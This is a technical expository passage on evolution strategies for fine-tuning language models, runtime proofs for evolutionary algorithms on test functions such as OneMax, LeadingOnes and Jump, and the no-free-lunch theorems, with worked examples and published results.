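Take a network with two weights and the score F = −(w₁ − 2)² − (w₂ + 1)², which is highest at (2, −1). At θ = (0, 0) the score is −5 and the true gradient is (4, −2). Here are four copies with σ = 0.1 and noise chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

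| Noise ε | Weights of the copy | Score F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | −4.82 | (−4.82, −4.82) |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | −4.42 | (−4.42, 4.42) |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −5.62 | (5.62, −5.62) |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −5.22 | (5.22, 5.22) |
| Average | | −5.02 | (0.4, −0.2) |

Dividing the last average by σ gives (4, −2), which is exactly the gradient. Adding a tenth of the gradient to θ moves it to (0.4, −0.2) and raises the score to −3.2.

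Random noise rarely balances so well. With only the first two copies, the formula gives (−46.2, −2), a large move in the wrong direction for the first weight. Subtracting the average score from each score before applying the formula gives (0, −2), which is right for the second weight and leaves the first unchanged. Practical versions therefore use each copy's score relative to the others.

### How the cost grows with the number of weights

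*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits each update into a part along the gradient and a random part at right angles to it. If the score changes linearly near θ and the step size is α, the part along the gradient has an expected length of α. The random part has a typical length of α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the part along the gradient. Making them equal would take about 7 billion copies.

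Some limits also apply regardless of the update rule. For some evolution strategies, mathematicians had proved that the distance to the best point shrinks by at most a constant factor per step, and that this factor approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, extended this result to a very wide class of methods that only compare candidates' scores. *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension* improves some of these bounds and adds results for discrete problems.

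A counting argument shows where such limits come from. Suppose a search has to find each of d weights to within a thousandth of its range. There are 1,000^d possible answers, and a yes-or-no comparison can at best halve the number that remain, so the search needs about 10d comparisons. Ranking 30 copies in each generation gives at most as much information as 108 comparisons, so finding 7 billion weights takes at least 650 million generations. Using the scores themselves gives more information than ranking. But a test with 800 questions has only 801 possible scores, so 30 copies give at most as much information as 290 comparisons, and the search still needs about 240 million generations.

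Yet researchers have fine-tuned language models this way in a few hundred generations. The bound applies to finding one particular point, but a pretrained model may have a great many good settings nearby. Most directions may also have little effect on the score. In a simple quadratic model, the random part of an update lowers the score by about α²/(2N) times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Directions in which the score is flat add nothing to that sum, however many there are.

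Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning has this low effective dimension. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning often works within a small random subspace of the weights, and that a model can learn mathematical reasoning tasks when only 13 parameters change. It also cites evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward.

### Games and simulated robots

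Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to modern networks in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), testing it on Atari video games and simulated robots. The standard approach to such tasks is reinforcement learning, where the network acts partly at random and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Most versions use backpropagation, which computes a network's gradient by working backwards from its output.

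Evolution strategies performed about as well but needed more data. They made up for this by running in parallel. Each worker can recreate the others' noise from a shared list of random seeds, so the workers exchange only scores, not weights. With over a thousand workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes, and an hour of training gave competitive results on most Atari games.

In the same year, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues used a plain genetic algorithm, with mutation but no crossover, to train networks of up to about four million weights. The algorithm was competitive with the reinforcement learning methods of the time on Atari games, and training took about an hour on 720 processor cores.

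*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes two other early studies. In one, an evolution strategy with a large enough population came close to ordinary gradient descent on an image network with about three million weights. In the other, an evolution strategy found networks of nearly 167,000 weights that tolerated random changes to their weights better than those found with a conventional gradient estimate. This tolerance follows from the derivation above, since the method raises the average score of the noisy copies and not just the score of θ.

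### Fine-tuning language models with 30 copies

Qiu and colleagues applied evolution strategies to every weight of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per generation. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared the results with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and gave every method the same number of training evaluations. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

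| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outperformed the reinforcement learning methods on all seven models, although the researchers tuned those methods for each model and used the same settings for every run of the evolution strategy.

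In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same evolution strategy on two of the smaller models and got a different ranking. On Countdown, GRPO reached 56.4 percent with Qwen2.5 1.5B, against 53.0 for the evolution strategy, and 37.6 percent with Llama 3.2 1B, against 15.2. On three sets of mathematics problems, the two methods were within about four points of each other, and GRPO was ahead in five of six comparisons.

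On Countdown with the Llama model, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO scored 13.0 percent in the first and 37.6 percent in the second. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ in their GRPO software, settings or evaluation. The first study probably understated how well GRPO can do with that model. Evolution strategies can clearly fine-tune language models, but the evidence that they do it better than reinforcement learning is weak.

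### Progress when every copy is worse

One possible reason 30 copies are enough is that improvements are common near a large pretrained model, as *Neural Thickets* reports, so a small random sample contains several. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) made 300 random changes at each of several noise levels and kept the best 20. In 12 of 18 models, some of the 20 still beat the original on new questions, and on average a fifth of them did.

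Changing a model's weights may not be what improves its accuracy. The Neural Thickets method selects the best models with altered weights and combines their answers by vote. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 63.3 to 74.7 percent. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports 81.3 percent from the same procedure with noise added to the model's output values and the weights unchanged.

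Evolution strategies can also work when no copy in the sample is better than the parent. Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 copies per generation and a fixed set of 800 problems. At first many copies beat the parent. Partway through training almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with a 60,000-weight network that recognises handwritten digits.

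The two-weight example can reproduce this. With θ at (1.6, −0.8), the score is −0.20. The same four noise vectors with σ = 1 produce copies that score −1.80, −1.00, −3.40 and −2.60, all worse than the parent, because each has moved past the peak or away from it. The estimator still gives (0.8, −0.4), and a quarter of that step takes θ to (1.8, −0.9), where the score is −0.05.

This works because all four jumps have the same length, so each copy loses the same 2 points to the curvature of the score. The remaining differences between the copies show which direction is uphill. In high dimensions, almost all random noise vectors also have about the same length.

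Two further experiments support this explanation. When Dailey and colleagues reduced the noise, more copies beat the parent, but training made much less progress because the differences between copies became too small to measure reliably. When they took a small step in the direction of the best copy alone, the model improved, but less than with the weighted average of all 30. Averaging keeps the useful part of the update and shrinks the random part by a factor of √N. By contrast, the selection algorithms in earlier sections could only keep the parent when no offspring was better.

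### EGGROLL and larger populations

Testing many copies of a large model is slow partly because each copy has its own weights. A graphics processor normally loads a weight once and uses it for many inputs, but with ordinary noise it has to load or generate new numbers for every copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called EGGROLL that reduces this extra work.

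Consider a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Ordinary noise for it consists of 16.8 million numbers. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws two lists, a and b, of 4,096 numbers each, and uses every product of a number from a and a number from b as the noise. For an input x, the copy then computes

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b · x)

All copies share W, so the processor can compute Wx for many of them together, and the last term takes little computation. Sarkar and colleagues report a more than hundredfold increase in training speed for billion-weight models with large populations. The noise in each copy is restricted to rank one, but the update combines the noise from many copies, so it can change the matrix in any way.

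The restriction seems to make updates only slightly less accurate. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that for a matrix of this size, the restriction increases the random error of an update by 0.098 percent if the score is locally linear. They also constructed a score on which EGGROLL moves away from the best point, but this can't happen on a quadratic score.

Sarkar and colleagues used populations of up to 1,048,576 to train a small language model from scratch. Its weights were 8-bit whole numbers, which ordinary gradient descent can't adjust smoothly. The model needed 3.40 bits per byte of new text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a Transformer, the usual type of language model, trained with a basic form of gradient descent. However, training the evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the two networks had different designs.

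They also fine-tuned models from the RWKV-7 family. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35 percent with EGGROLL and 23 percent with GRPO, using the same hardware for the same time. Training a 14-billion-weight model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs raised its score from 13 to 30 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 percent on AIME 2025. On HMMT 2025, another competition, its score rose only from 11 to 13 percent. The researchers had no GRPO result for this model because GRPO needed too much memory.

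EGGROLL tests every noise vector twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi then got more from each test with LOO-ROLL, a version that tests each vector only once and compares its score with the average score of the other copies. In the same running time, this change raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 71.2 to 79.1 percent on GSM8K and from 44.7 to 52.8 percent on MATH-500.

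With the same number of tests, LOO-ROLL halved the squared error of each update, but the final results did not differ significantly in 13 of 14 settings. The gains came from making more updates, for example about 523 instead of 200 in 29 hours. Much of the error in an update therefore seems to do little harm to performance on the task, which is expected if moving the weights in most directions barely affects it.

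The population size needed depends on the type of score as well as the model. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to reconcile reports that one pair of copies is enough with reports that about 30 are necessary. The first set of reports used a continuous error, while the second scored answers as right or wrong, which makes many pairs of copies tie. Rescaling the scores within each generation, as Qiu and colleagues did, causes another problem in small populations. With two copies, the rescaled scores are 1 and −1 whether the copies differ by one correct answer or by a hundred.

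### Forgetting and variety

A random change that doesn't affect the training score can still damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, where a model must choose a sensible continuation of a short text. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 percent below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

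After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Around 95 percent of the weights had changed by less than a millionth under GRPO, but far fewer had under the evolution strategy. Most of the evolution strategy's movement is probably noise. Qiu and colleagues used a step size of 0.0005 and 30 copies, and with those settings the random part of a single update changes a typical weight by about 0.00009, or 90 millionths.

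Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, agree that the weights move a long way but dispute that this has to cause forgetting. They found that a small share of the larger changes accounted for the improvement on the trained task, and that other abilities largely survived under suitable settings. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples. The risk of forgetting thus depends on the training setup, and one HellaSwag curve can't establish how large it is in general. *Hyper-ES* (2026) proposes limiting the drift by searching only a small space of directions known to reduce the error.

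Ba and colleagues also gave both methods the same amount of computation and measured how often at least one of several sampled answers was correct. GRPO improved the first answer more, but the evolution strategy did better on average with 16 or 32 answers. After training on GSM8K, models trained with GRPO did worse than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 answers in 15 of 18 comparisons. They had concentrated on a narrower range of answers. The difference matters when a program can check many answers and keep a correct one, as in the program searches of the previous section.

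### When to use backpropagation

If the score has a usable derivative and the gradient computation fits in memory, backpropagation is normally the better tool. *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime* (2025) gives a common rule of thumb that the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so one gradient step takes about as long as three forward runs on the same data. An evolution strategy with 30 copies needs 30 forward runs, and its update is almost at right angles to the gradient. Training a language model from scratch is the clearest case for backpropagation, because every word of the training text provides a differentiable error.

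Evolution strategies are more attractive when part of the system has no derivative, such as 8-bit weights or an external program the network calls. They can also optimise a score for a whole set of answers, such as whether any of them is correct. They need less memory because they don't store the intermediate results that backpropagation requires. They suit hardware that can run many copies of the network easily but has slow connections between machines, since the machines exchange only scores.

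Evolution strategies may also have an advantage on long tasks. Reinforcement learning usually makes a random choice at every step, so the more steps there are before the score arrives, the harder it is to tell which choices led to it. An evolution strategy randomly changes each copy's weights once, and the copy can then act without further randomness. Qiu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis from 2019 in which the work needed to search over actions grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, and the work needed to search over weights grows with the square of the number of weights. The results with 30 copies show that the number of weights is a poor guide to the difficulty of fine-tuning, since by that analysis evolution should be impractical with billions of weights. On the reasoning tasks that Ba and colleagues tested, where the score also arrives only after a long answer,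 GRPO still gained more in single-answer accuracy.

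## When the search is sure to succeed and how long it takes

The experiments so far show how long a search took on the tasks researchers tried, but for some simple scores, mathematicians can prove how long a search will take. They treat this separately from whether a search will ever find the best candidate, because almost any search will, given unlimited time.

### Finding the best candidate eventually

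*Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Günter Rudolph, 1994) proved that the standard genetic algorithm on bit strings does not converge, meaning that the probability that the current population contains a best string does not tend to 1. This holds for any scoring function and any starting population. The algorithm uses crossover, flips each bit with a fixed probability, and selects strings in proportion to their scores. Mutation can turn any population into any other in one generation, so there is always some minimum chance that the next population contains no best string, and the algorithm finds and loses the best string infinitely often.

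The remedy is to keep a copy of the best string found so far. With this change, the algorithm finds the best possible string with probability one and never loses it. The search doesn't have to use the copy.

Rudolph's survey *Finite Markov Chain Results in Evolutionary Computation* gives a more general theorem with a short proof. It assumes that a series of mutations can lead from any candidate to any other, that every candidate has some minimum chance of getting through crossover and selection unchanged, and that the best candidate found so far always survives. Then there is a number of generations g and a probability ε > 0 such that, from any starting point, the search finds the best possible candidate within g generations with probability at least ε. The chance that the search has not succeeded after mg generations is at most (1 − ε)^m, which tends to zero as m grows.

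This guarantee is weak because ε can be extremely small. If mutation flips each of 100 bits with probability 1/100 and every bit is wrong, the chance of correcting them all at once is 1 in 10^200. The guarantee is then only that the average wait is at most 10^200 evaluations. Testing random strings takes 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, evaluations on average, and a program that tests each string once is certain to finish within that number. Blind random search also satisfies the theorem, as long as it remembers the best string. Rudolph himself wrote in 1994 that knowing an algorithm converges is "not of practical interest", because a computer can list every candidate in a finite space.

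A useful bound on search time has to take the score into account. Rudolph's survey describes Aytug and Koehler's attempt to bound the number of generations without using the score. The settings that minimised their bound turned the genetic algorithm into random search with a population of one.

### The (1+1) algorithm and OneMax

Most proofs about running time start with the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, or (1+1) EA, which has one parent and one child:

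```
x = random string of n bits
repeat forever:
    y = copy of x, flipping each bit with probability 1/n
    if score(y) >= score(x):
        x = y
```

The running time is the number of evaluations until the algorithm first tests a best string. The algorithm doesn't have to detect that it has found one, so the analysis needs no stopping rule.

The (1+1) EA can be slower than random guessing. On a problem called Needle, one string scores 1 and all the others score 0. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) gives an exact formula for the algorithm's average time on this problem, which comes to about 1.58 × 2^n evaluations, compared with 2^n for random guessing. The algorithm is slower because mutation leaves the string unchanged about 37 percent of the time, which wastes an evaluation.

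OneMax is a much easier problem, where the score is the number of ones in the string. Suppose i bits are still 0. The score is sure to rise if mutation flips one of those bits and nothing else. The probability of this is

i · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≥ i/(en)

where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/i evaluations. Since the number of ones never falls, adding up the waits for every i from n down to 1 gives a bound on the total:

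en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≤ en(ln n + 1)

This is on the order of n log n, meaning that for large n it is at most a constant times n log n. For 100 bits, the waits are:

| Zeros left | Average wait for the next improvement, at most |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5 |
| 10 | 27 |
| 2 | 135 |
| 1 | 270 |

A random string already has about 50 ones, and the waits from there add up to at most about 1,220 evaluations. More than a fifth of that total is the wait for the last bit.

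The exact average differs from e·n·ln n by a term that grows no faster than n. For n = 100, e·n·ln n is about 1,250, and the remaining term is negative by the calculation above, so about 1,250 evaluations are enough, on average, to find one string among 1.3 × 10^30. Doerr, Johannsen and Winzen (2011) proved in *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* that the (1+1) EA takes at least as long, on average, on any other score with a single best string as it does on OneMax.

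### Linear functions and drift

A linear function gives each bit a weight and adds up the weights of the bits that are 1. With weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the score is the number the string represents in binary. The (1+1) EA may then replace 0111 with 1000, because 8 is more than 7, even though this reduces the number of ones from three to one. The argument for OneMax fails here because the number of ones can decrease.

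Witt (2018), in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA*, proved that the average time is e·n·ln n plus a term of order at most n for every linear function with nonzero weights, however unequal they are. His proof uses drift analysis, which tracks a number, called the potential, that measures how far the search still has to go. Lengler (2018), in *Drift Analysis*, divides the method into three steps: choosing a potential, working out how much it falls on average in one step of the search, and using a theorem to convert this into a time. According to Lengler, the choice of potential often contains the main idea of the proof.

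The multiplicative drift theorem applies when progress is proportional to the remaining distance. Let X_t ≥ 0 be the potential after t steps, with X_t = 0 exactly when the search has reached its goal, and let s_min be the smallest positive value that it can take. Suppose there is a δ > 0 such that, for every s > 0 that can occur,

E[X_t − X_{t+1} | X_t = s] ≥ δs

Then the time T to reach the goal from a starting value s₀ satisfies

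E[T] ≤ (1 + ln(s₀/s_min))/δ

The proof uses the logarithm of X, which falls by at least δ on average when X falls by a fraction δ on average. If a quantity starts at L, can't go below zero and falls by at least δ per step on average, it reaches zero within L/δ steps on average.

For OneMax, let X be the number of zeros. With s zeros left, the chance of an improvement is at least s/(en), so δ = 1/(en). The smallest positive value is 1 and the average starting value is n/2, which gives a bound of en(1 + ln(n/2)), or about 1,340 evaluations for 100 bits. Witt's version of the theorem also shows that fewer than 0.7 percent of runs take more than about 2,600 evaluations, even if all 100 bits start at 0.

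Using the gap between the current score and the best possible one as the potential can give a loose bound. For the binary-number score, this gap also shrinks by at least a fraction 1/(en) per step on average, but it starts at around 2^99, so the theorem gives a bound of about 19,000 evaluations, roughly 15 times the true figure. Doerr and colleagues instead used a potential with weights between 1 and 2 for every linear function, which keeps the starting value small and gives a bound of order n log n.

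Witt's result also explains the usual choice of mutation rate, 1/n. If each bit flips with probability c/n, the average time on a linear function is about (e^c/c)·n·ln n, which is lowest for c = 1. Doubling that rate makes the search about 36 percent slower, and halving it about 21 percent slower. Witt also proved that no algorithm that creates new strings only by flipping bits independently at a fixed rate can beat the average time for c = 1, apart from lower-order terms, whatever population it keeps.

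### LeadingOnes

The search can take much longer even when the score rises all the way to the best string. LeadingOnes counts the ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. When the first k bits are 1 and the next is 0, the score rises only if mutation flips that 0 and leaves the first k bits unchanged. The average wait for such a mutation is between n and en evaluations. There are at most n improvements, so the search takes at most en² evaluations on average.

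The real figure is lower because the bits further right have not yet affected the score. They are ones half the time, so an improvement often gains more than one point. The exact average, which Doerr and Kelley quote from earlier work, is

½n²((1 − 1/n)^(1−n) − (1 − 1/n))

or about 0.86n². For 100 bits, this is about 8,600 evaluations, nearly seven times as many as for OneMax. A mutation rate of about 1.59/n reduces it to 0.77n². The best strategy is to lower the rate as the search proceeds, using 1/(k + 1) when k leading ones are in place, which brings the average down to 0.68n².

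Rudolph proposed LeadingOnes as a counterexample to the idea that the (1+1) EA needs only order n log n evaluations whenever every string except the best has a better neighbour. His survey describes much harder landscapes, which have no local optimum but whose only rising path is exponentially long. A search that flips one bit at a time has to follow that path, while the (1+1) EA can take shortcuts by flipping several bits at once.

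### Waiting at a gap

In LeadingOnes, one flip is always enough to raise the score, but in Jump functions this stops being true near the end. A Jump function with gap k scores strings by their number of ones, except that strings with between n − k + 1 and n − 1 ones score worse than all others. For n = 100 and k = 3, the score rises up to 97 ones, then falls below all earlier scores at 98 and 99. To improve from 97 ones, the (1+1) EA has to flip exactly the three remaining zeros in one mutation.

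The probability of flipping k particular bits and no others is (1/n)^k(1 − 1/n)^(n−k), so the average wait is

n^k · (1 − 1/n)^(k−n)

For 100 bits, this is about 2.7 million evaluations for k = 3 and 2.5 × 10^20 for k = 10. At a million evaluations per second, a gap of 3 takes less than three seconds and a gap of 10 takes about eight million years. The climb to the edge of the gap takes fewer than 750 evaluations on average in both cases.

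A higher mutation rate helps because the algorithm now needs to flip k bits at once. The best rate for crossing the gap is k/n, but choosing it requires knowing k. Heavy-tailed mutation avoids this requirement by drawing a new rate for every child. One version picks a whole number r between 1 and n/2 with probability proportional to r^(−1.5) and flips each bit with probability r/n. Small values of r are the most common, but large ones still occur fairly often.

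Crossover can combine two parents that have crossed different parts of the gap. Suppose both parents are at its edge and have no zeros in common. They differ in 2k places, and in each of these exactly one parent has a 1. If the child takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, it gets all the ones with probability 1/4^k. With 100 bits, the average waits at the gap are:

| Method | k = 3 | k = 10 |
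|---|---|---|
| Mutation at rate 1/n | 2.7 million | 2.5 × 10^20 |
| Mutation at rate k/n | 710,000 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Heavy-tailed mutation | 1.7 million | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Crossover of parents with no shared zeros, then mutation at rate 1/n | 165 | 2.3 million |

Heavy-tailed mutation draws r = k with a probability of at least about 1/(2.6·k^1.5), so its wait is at most about 2.6·k^1.5 times the wait at the ideal rate. It also makes mutations of exactly one bit rarer than they are at the standard rate of 1/n, so the last steps of OneMax take about 1.7 times as long for n = 100. For a fixed k, the wait at the gap still grows in proportion to n^k, but for large k the constant is much smaller than at the standard rate.

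### A proof that crossover helps

The last row of the table assumes that the parents share no zeros. If both descend from the same recent ancestor, they may have the same zeros, and crossover then produces only copies. A proof therefore has to show how the parents come to differ.

Separate runs can provide it. The search makes two independent runs of the (1+1) EA and stops each when it reaches the edge of the gap. All positions count equally in a Jump function, so each run's k zeros are equally likely to be in any k positions. For n = 100 and k = 3, the two runs share no zeros with probability 91 percent. The search then crosses the two strings, with mutation, up to 400 times, and starts again with two new runs if no child is the best string. Each round takes at most about 1,840 evaluations on average and succeeds with probability at least 83 percent. The whole search therefore takes at most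 about 2,220 evaluations on average, compared with 2.7 million for one (1+1) EA.

Crossover's advantage over mutation grows quickly with the gap k. If k is about log₂ n, 4^k is about n², so crossover needs only a polynomial number of tries. Mutation at rate 1/n needs around n^(log₂ n) tries, which grows faster than any polynomial. A gap of 10 with 100 bits is harder, because two runs share at least one zero two-thirds of the time. But the same scheme with 100,000 crossings per round still takes fewer than ten million evaluations on average.

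This scheme fits Jump functions unusually well. It stops the runs at the right time, and each run's string happens to have ones where the other's has zeros. In an ordinary population, selection can spread one string's descendants until the parents are nearly identical, as hitchhiking did on the Royal Road functions, so a proof for such an algorithm also has to show that mutation restores enough variety in time.

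### Sampling from a distribution

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms replace the population with a probability distribution over candidates. The compact genetic algorithm, one of the simplest, stores the probability that each bit is 1, keeping it between 1/n and 1 − 1/n. In each step, it draws two strings and compares their scores. Wherever the strings differ, it moves the stored probability by 1/μ towards the better string's bit. μ acts like a population size, since a larger μ reduces the effect of each comparison.

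Such an algorithm can cross a gap without keeping any string inside it. Suppose each of 100 bits has a probability of 0.95 of being 1. The samples have five zeros on average, so most of them are outside a gap of 3, where strings with more ones still score higher. About one sample in 169 is all ones. The (1+1) EA, by contrast, makes small changes to a single string, and when that string is at the edge of the gap, the scores don't indicate which direction to take.

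Doerr (2020), in *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions*, proved that with a suitable μ, the algorithm very probably finds the best string in order n log n evaluations if the gap k is at most (ln n)/20 − 1. This is the same order as for OneMax, so a small gap increases the time by at most a constant factor. However, the condition allows a gap of 3 only when n is greater than 10^34. On strings of practical length, the algorithm may well do better than the theorem guarantees. For large gaps, Doerr proved that the time is at least exponential in k for every choice of μ.

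The compact genetic algorithm isn't always the better choice. Chwiałkowski, Doerr and Krejca (2025) proved in *Runtime Analysis of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on the LeadingOnes Benchmark* that it needs at most order n² log³ n evaluations on LeadingOnes, slightly worse than the (1+1) EA's n². They have no matching lower bound, so the difference may be due to the proof. Earlier work proved that the compact genetic algorithm is slower than the (1+1) EA on the binary-number score. Its advantage is clearer when scores are noisy, since with a large enough μ it can solve OneMax under very strong noise.

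### Populations with several objectives

When a search has several objectives, it needs a population to hold the different trade-offs. In OneMinMax, a standard test problem, the objectives are to maximize both the number of ones and the number of zeros in a string of n bits. Every string is on the Pareto front, since adding a one removes a zero. The goal is a population that includes a string for every possible number of ones, from 0 to n.

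In *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III*, Opris (2025) compared NSGA-II and NSGA-III, two widely used algorithms for such problems, which use different rules to keep the survivors spread out along the front. He proved that on OneMinMax, with a population of size μ, NSGA-III is faster by a factor of order μ/n. He calls this surprising because NSGA-III is best known for handling more than three objectives, and this problem has two.

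The proof covers populations from n + 1 up to order n√(log n), so the factor can't be larger than order √(log n). For n = 100, √(ln n) is about 2. The result is more useful for explaining how population size affects the two algorithms than for choosing between them.

### From test functions to practical problems

The best mutation rate is 1/n for OneMax, 1.59/n for LeadingOnes and k/n for crossing the gap in a Jump function. Someone with a new problem usually doesn't know which of these it resembles, and different stages of one search may resemble different functions. They can't use the proofs to choose a rate until they have worked out a good deal about the landscape.

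Watching the search doesn't necessarily show how long the next improvement will take. On a 100-bit Jump function with a gap of 3, the score rises quickly and then stops. Another 100,000 evaluations bring no improvement about 96 percent of the time. The score levels off in the same way with a gap of 10, and also when the search has already found the best candidate, which the designer can recognize only by knowing the highest possible score. The next improvement could be seconds or millions of years away. On a trap function, where the score leads directly away from the best string, the wait can be even longer, up to n^n evaluations.

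If someone has proved a bound on the average time, restarts can make failure unlikely. Whatever the distribution of times, a run that lasts twice the average time has at most a one in two chance of failing, so the chance that ten independent runs all fail is below 1 in 1,000. For algorithms like the compact genetic algorithm, Doerr gives a related method that uses parallel runs with different settings of μ and performs nearly as well as the best setting. Without a bound, restarts are still often sensible, but nobody knows how long each run should last.

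Proofs also exist for problems other than artificial functions. Doerr and colleagues used multiplicative drift to bound the time the (1+1) EA takes to find minimum spanning trees, shortest paths and Euler tours, which are routes that use every connection in a network exactly once. Each of these problems already has a fast specialised algorithm, which is partly why mathematicians understand it well enough to analyse evolution on it. Dang and colleagues analysed evolved programs that only add and multiply in their proof for the largest-number problem, but they note that most theory still concerns bit strings.

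Proofs are also easier when a search makes steady progress. Doerr and Kelley point out that much less theory exists for large plateaus of equal scores, where there is no natural measure of progress. The Royal Road functions are an exception. For blocks of d bits, the (1+1) EA's time is of order 2^d(n/d)log(n/d + 1). On R1, which has eight blocks of eight bits, this is about 4,500, ignoring constant factors, close to the 6,179 evaluations that the random-mutation hill-climber needed. Many evolved circuits and programs also depend on long series of neutral changes, but their plateaus rarely have such a simple shape.

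Language models may reduce the work that such proofs take. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes a search algorithm, chooses a potential and proves a bound on the running time. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, then checks the proof. The system never compares algorithms by running them. With leading models, 12 of 15 runs across eight classes of problem produced a verified bound. On the CycleUncover problem, the model designed an algorithm that takes order n² evaluations, while the (1+1) EA takes exponential time.

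In 9 of the 12 runs, the bound was polynomial and didn't depend on heavy computation between evaluations. That condition matters because this kind of analysis counts only evaluations, so an algorithm can get a good bound by doing an enormous amount of other work. When Lehre asked for an algorithm and a proof in one step, the model returned random search or an incomplete proof. The full system also starts from a precise definition of the problem class and its basic properties. An engineer who scores antennas with a simulator can supply the simulator, but usually not a mathematical description of the landscape that it produces. (A guarantee needs some such restriction, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out an advantage over all possible scores.)

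## What cannot be evolved from scores alone

No search method can beat blind guessing on every score a designer might choose, so none can be a universal converter from behaviour to structure. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods, including blind guessing, perform equally well when averaged over all possible scoring functions.

The proof assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores, as on any digital computer. It gives every scoring function equal weight in the average. It counts only tests of new candidates and measures a search only by the scores it finds, not by its computing time.

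With three candidates, A, B and C, and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight scoring functions. Suppose one search tests A, B and C in that order. Another starts with B, then tests A next if B scored 1 and C next if B scored 0. These are the scores that each search finds, in order:

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed order | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 001 | 010 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 010 | 100 |
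| 0, 1, 1 | 011 | 101 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 001 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 101 | 011 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 111 | 111 |

Each search finds each of the eight sequences exactly once, so the two have the same average on any measure that depends only on the sequence, such as the number of tests before the first 1. Whatever a search has found so far, the next candidate scores 1 in exactly half of the functions still possible. Wolpert and Macready point out that, for the same reason, a search for the highest score does as well on average by moving downhill as by moving uphill.

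Real evolutionary algorithms often test the same candidate twice. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that this also breaks the theorem's conditions. But if scores have no noise, a repeated test only wastes time, as it did for the (1+1) EA on Needle.

If we now remove the two functions in which B's score differs from both of the others (010 and 101), six remain. When A scores 1, B also scores 1 in two of the three functions still possible, and C in only one. When A scores 0, C scores 1 in two of the three, and B in only one. A search that stays close to good candidates and moves away from bad ones now has an advantage, which is the heredity principle on a very small scale.

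### Why real problems break the premises

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain a sharper version of the theorem. All methods perform equally well on a set of equally likely scoring functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging any function's scores among the candidates gives a function that is also in the set. The six functions above don't meet this condition, because they include 001 but not 010.

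The set of all Needle functions does meet that condition, since moving the single winning string produces another Needle function. Every search of 100-bit strings that never tests the same string twice therefore needs the same average number of tests to find the winning string, (2^100 + 1)/2, or about 6.3 × 10^29.

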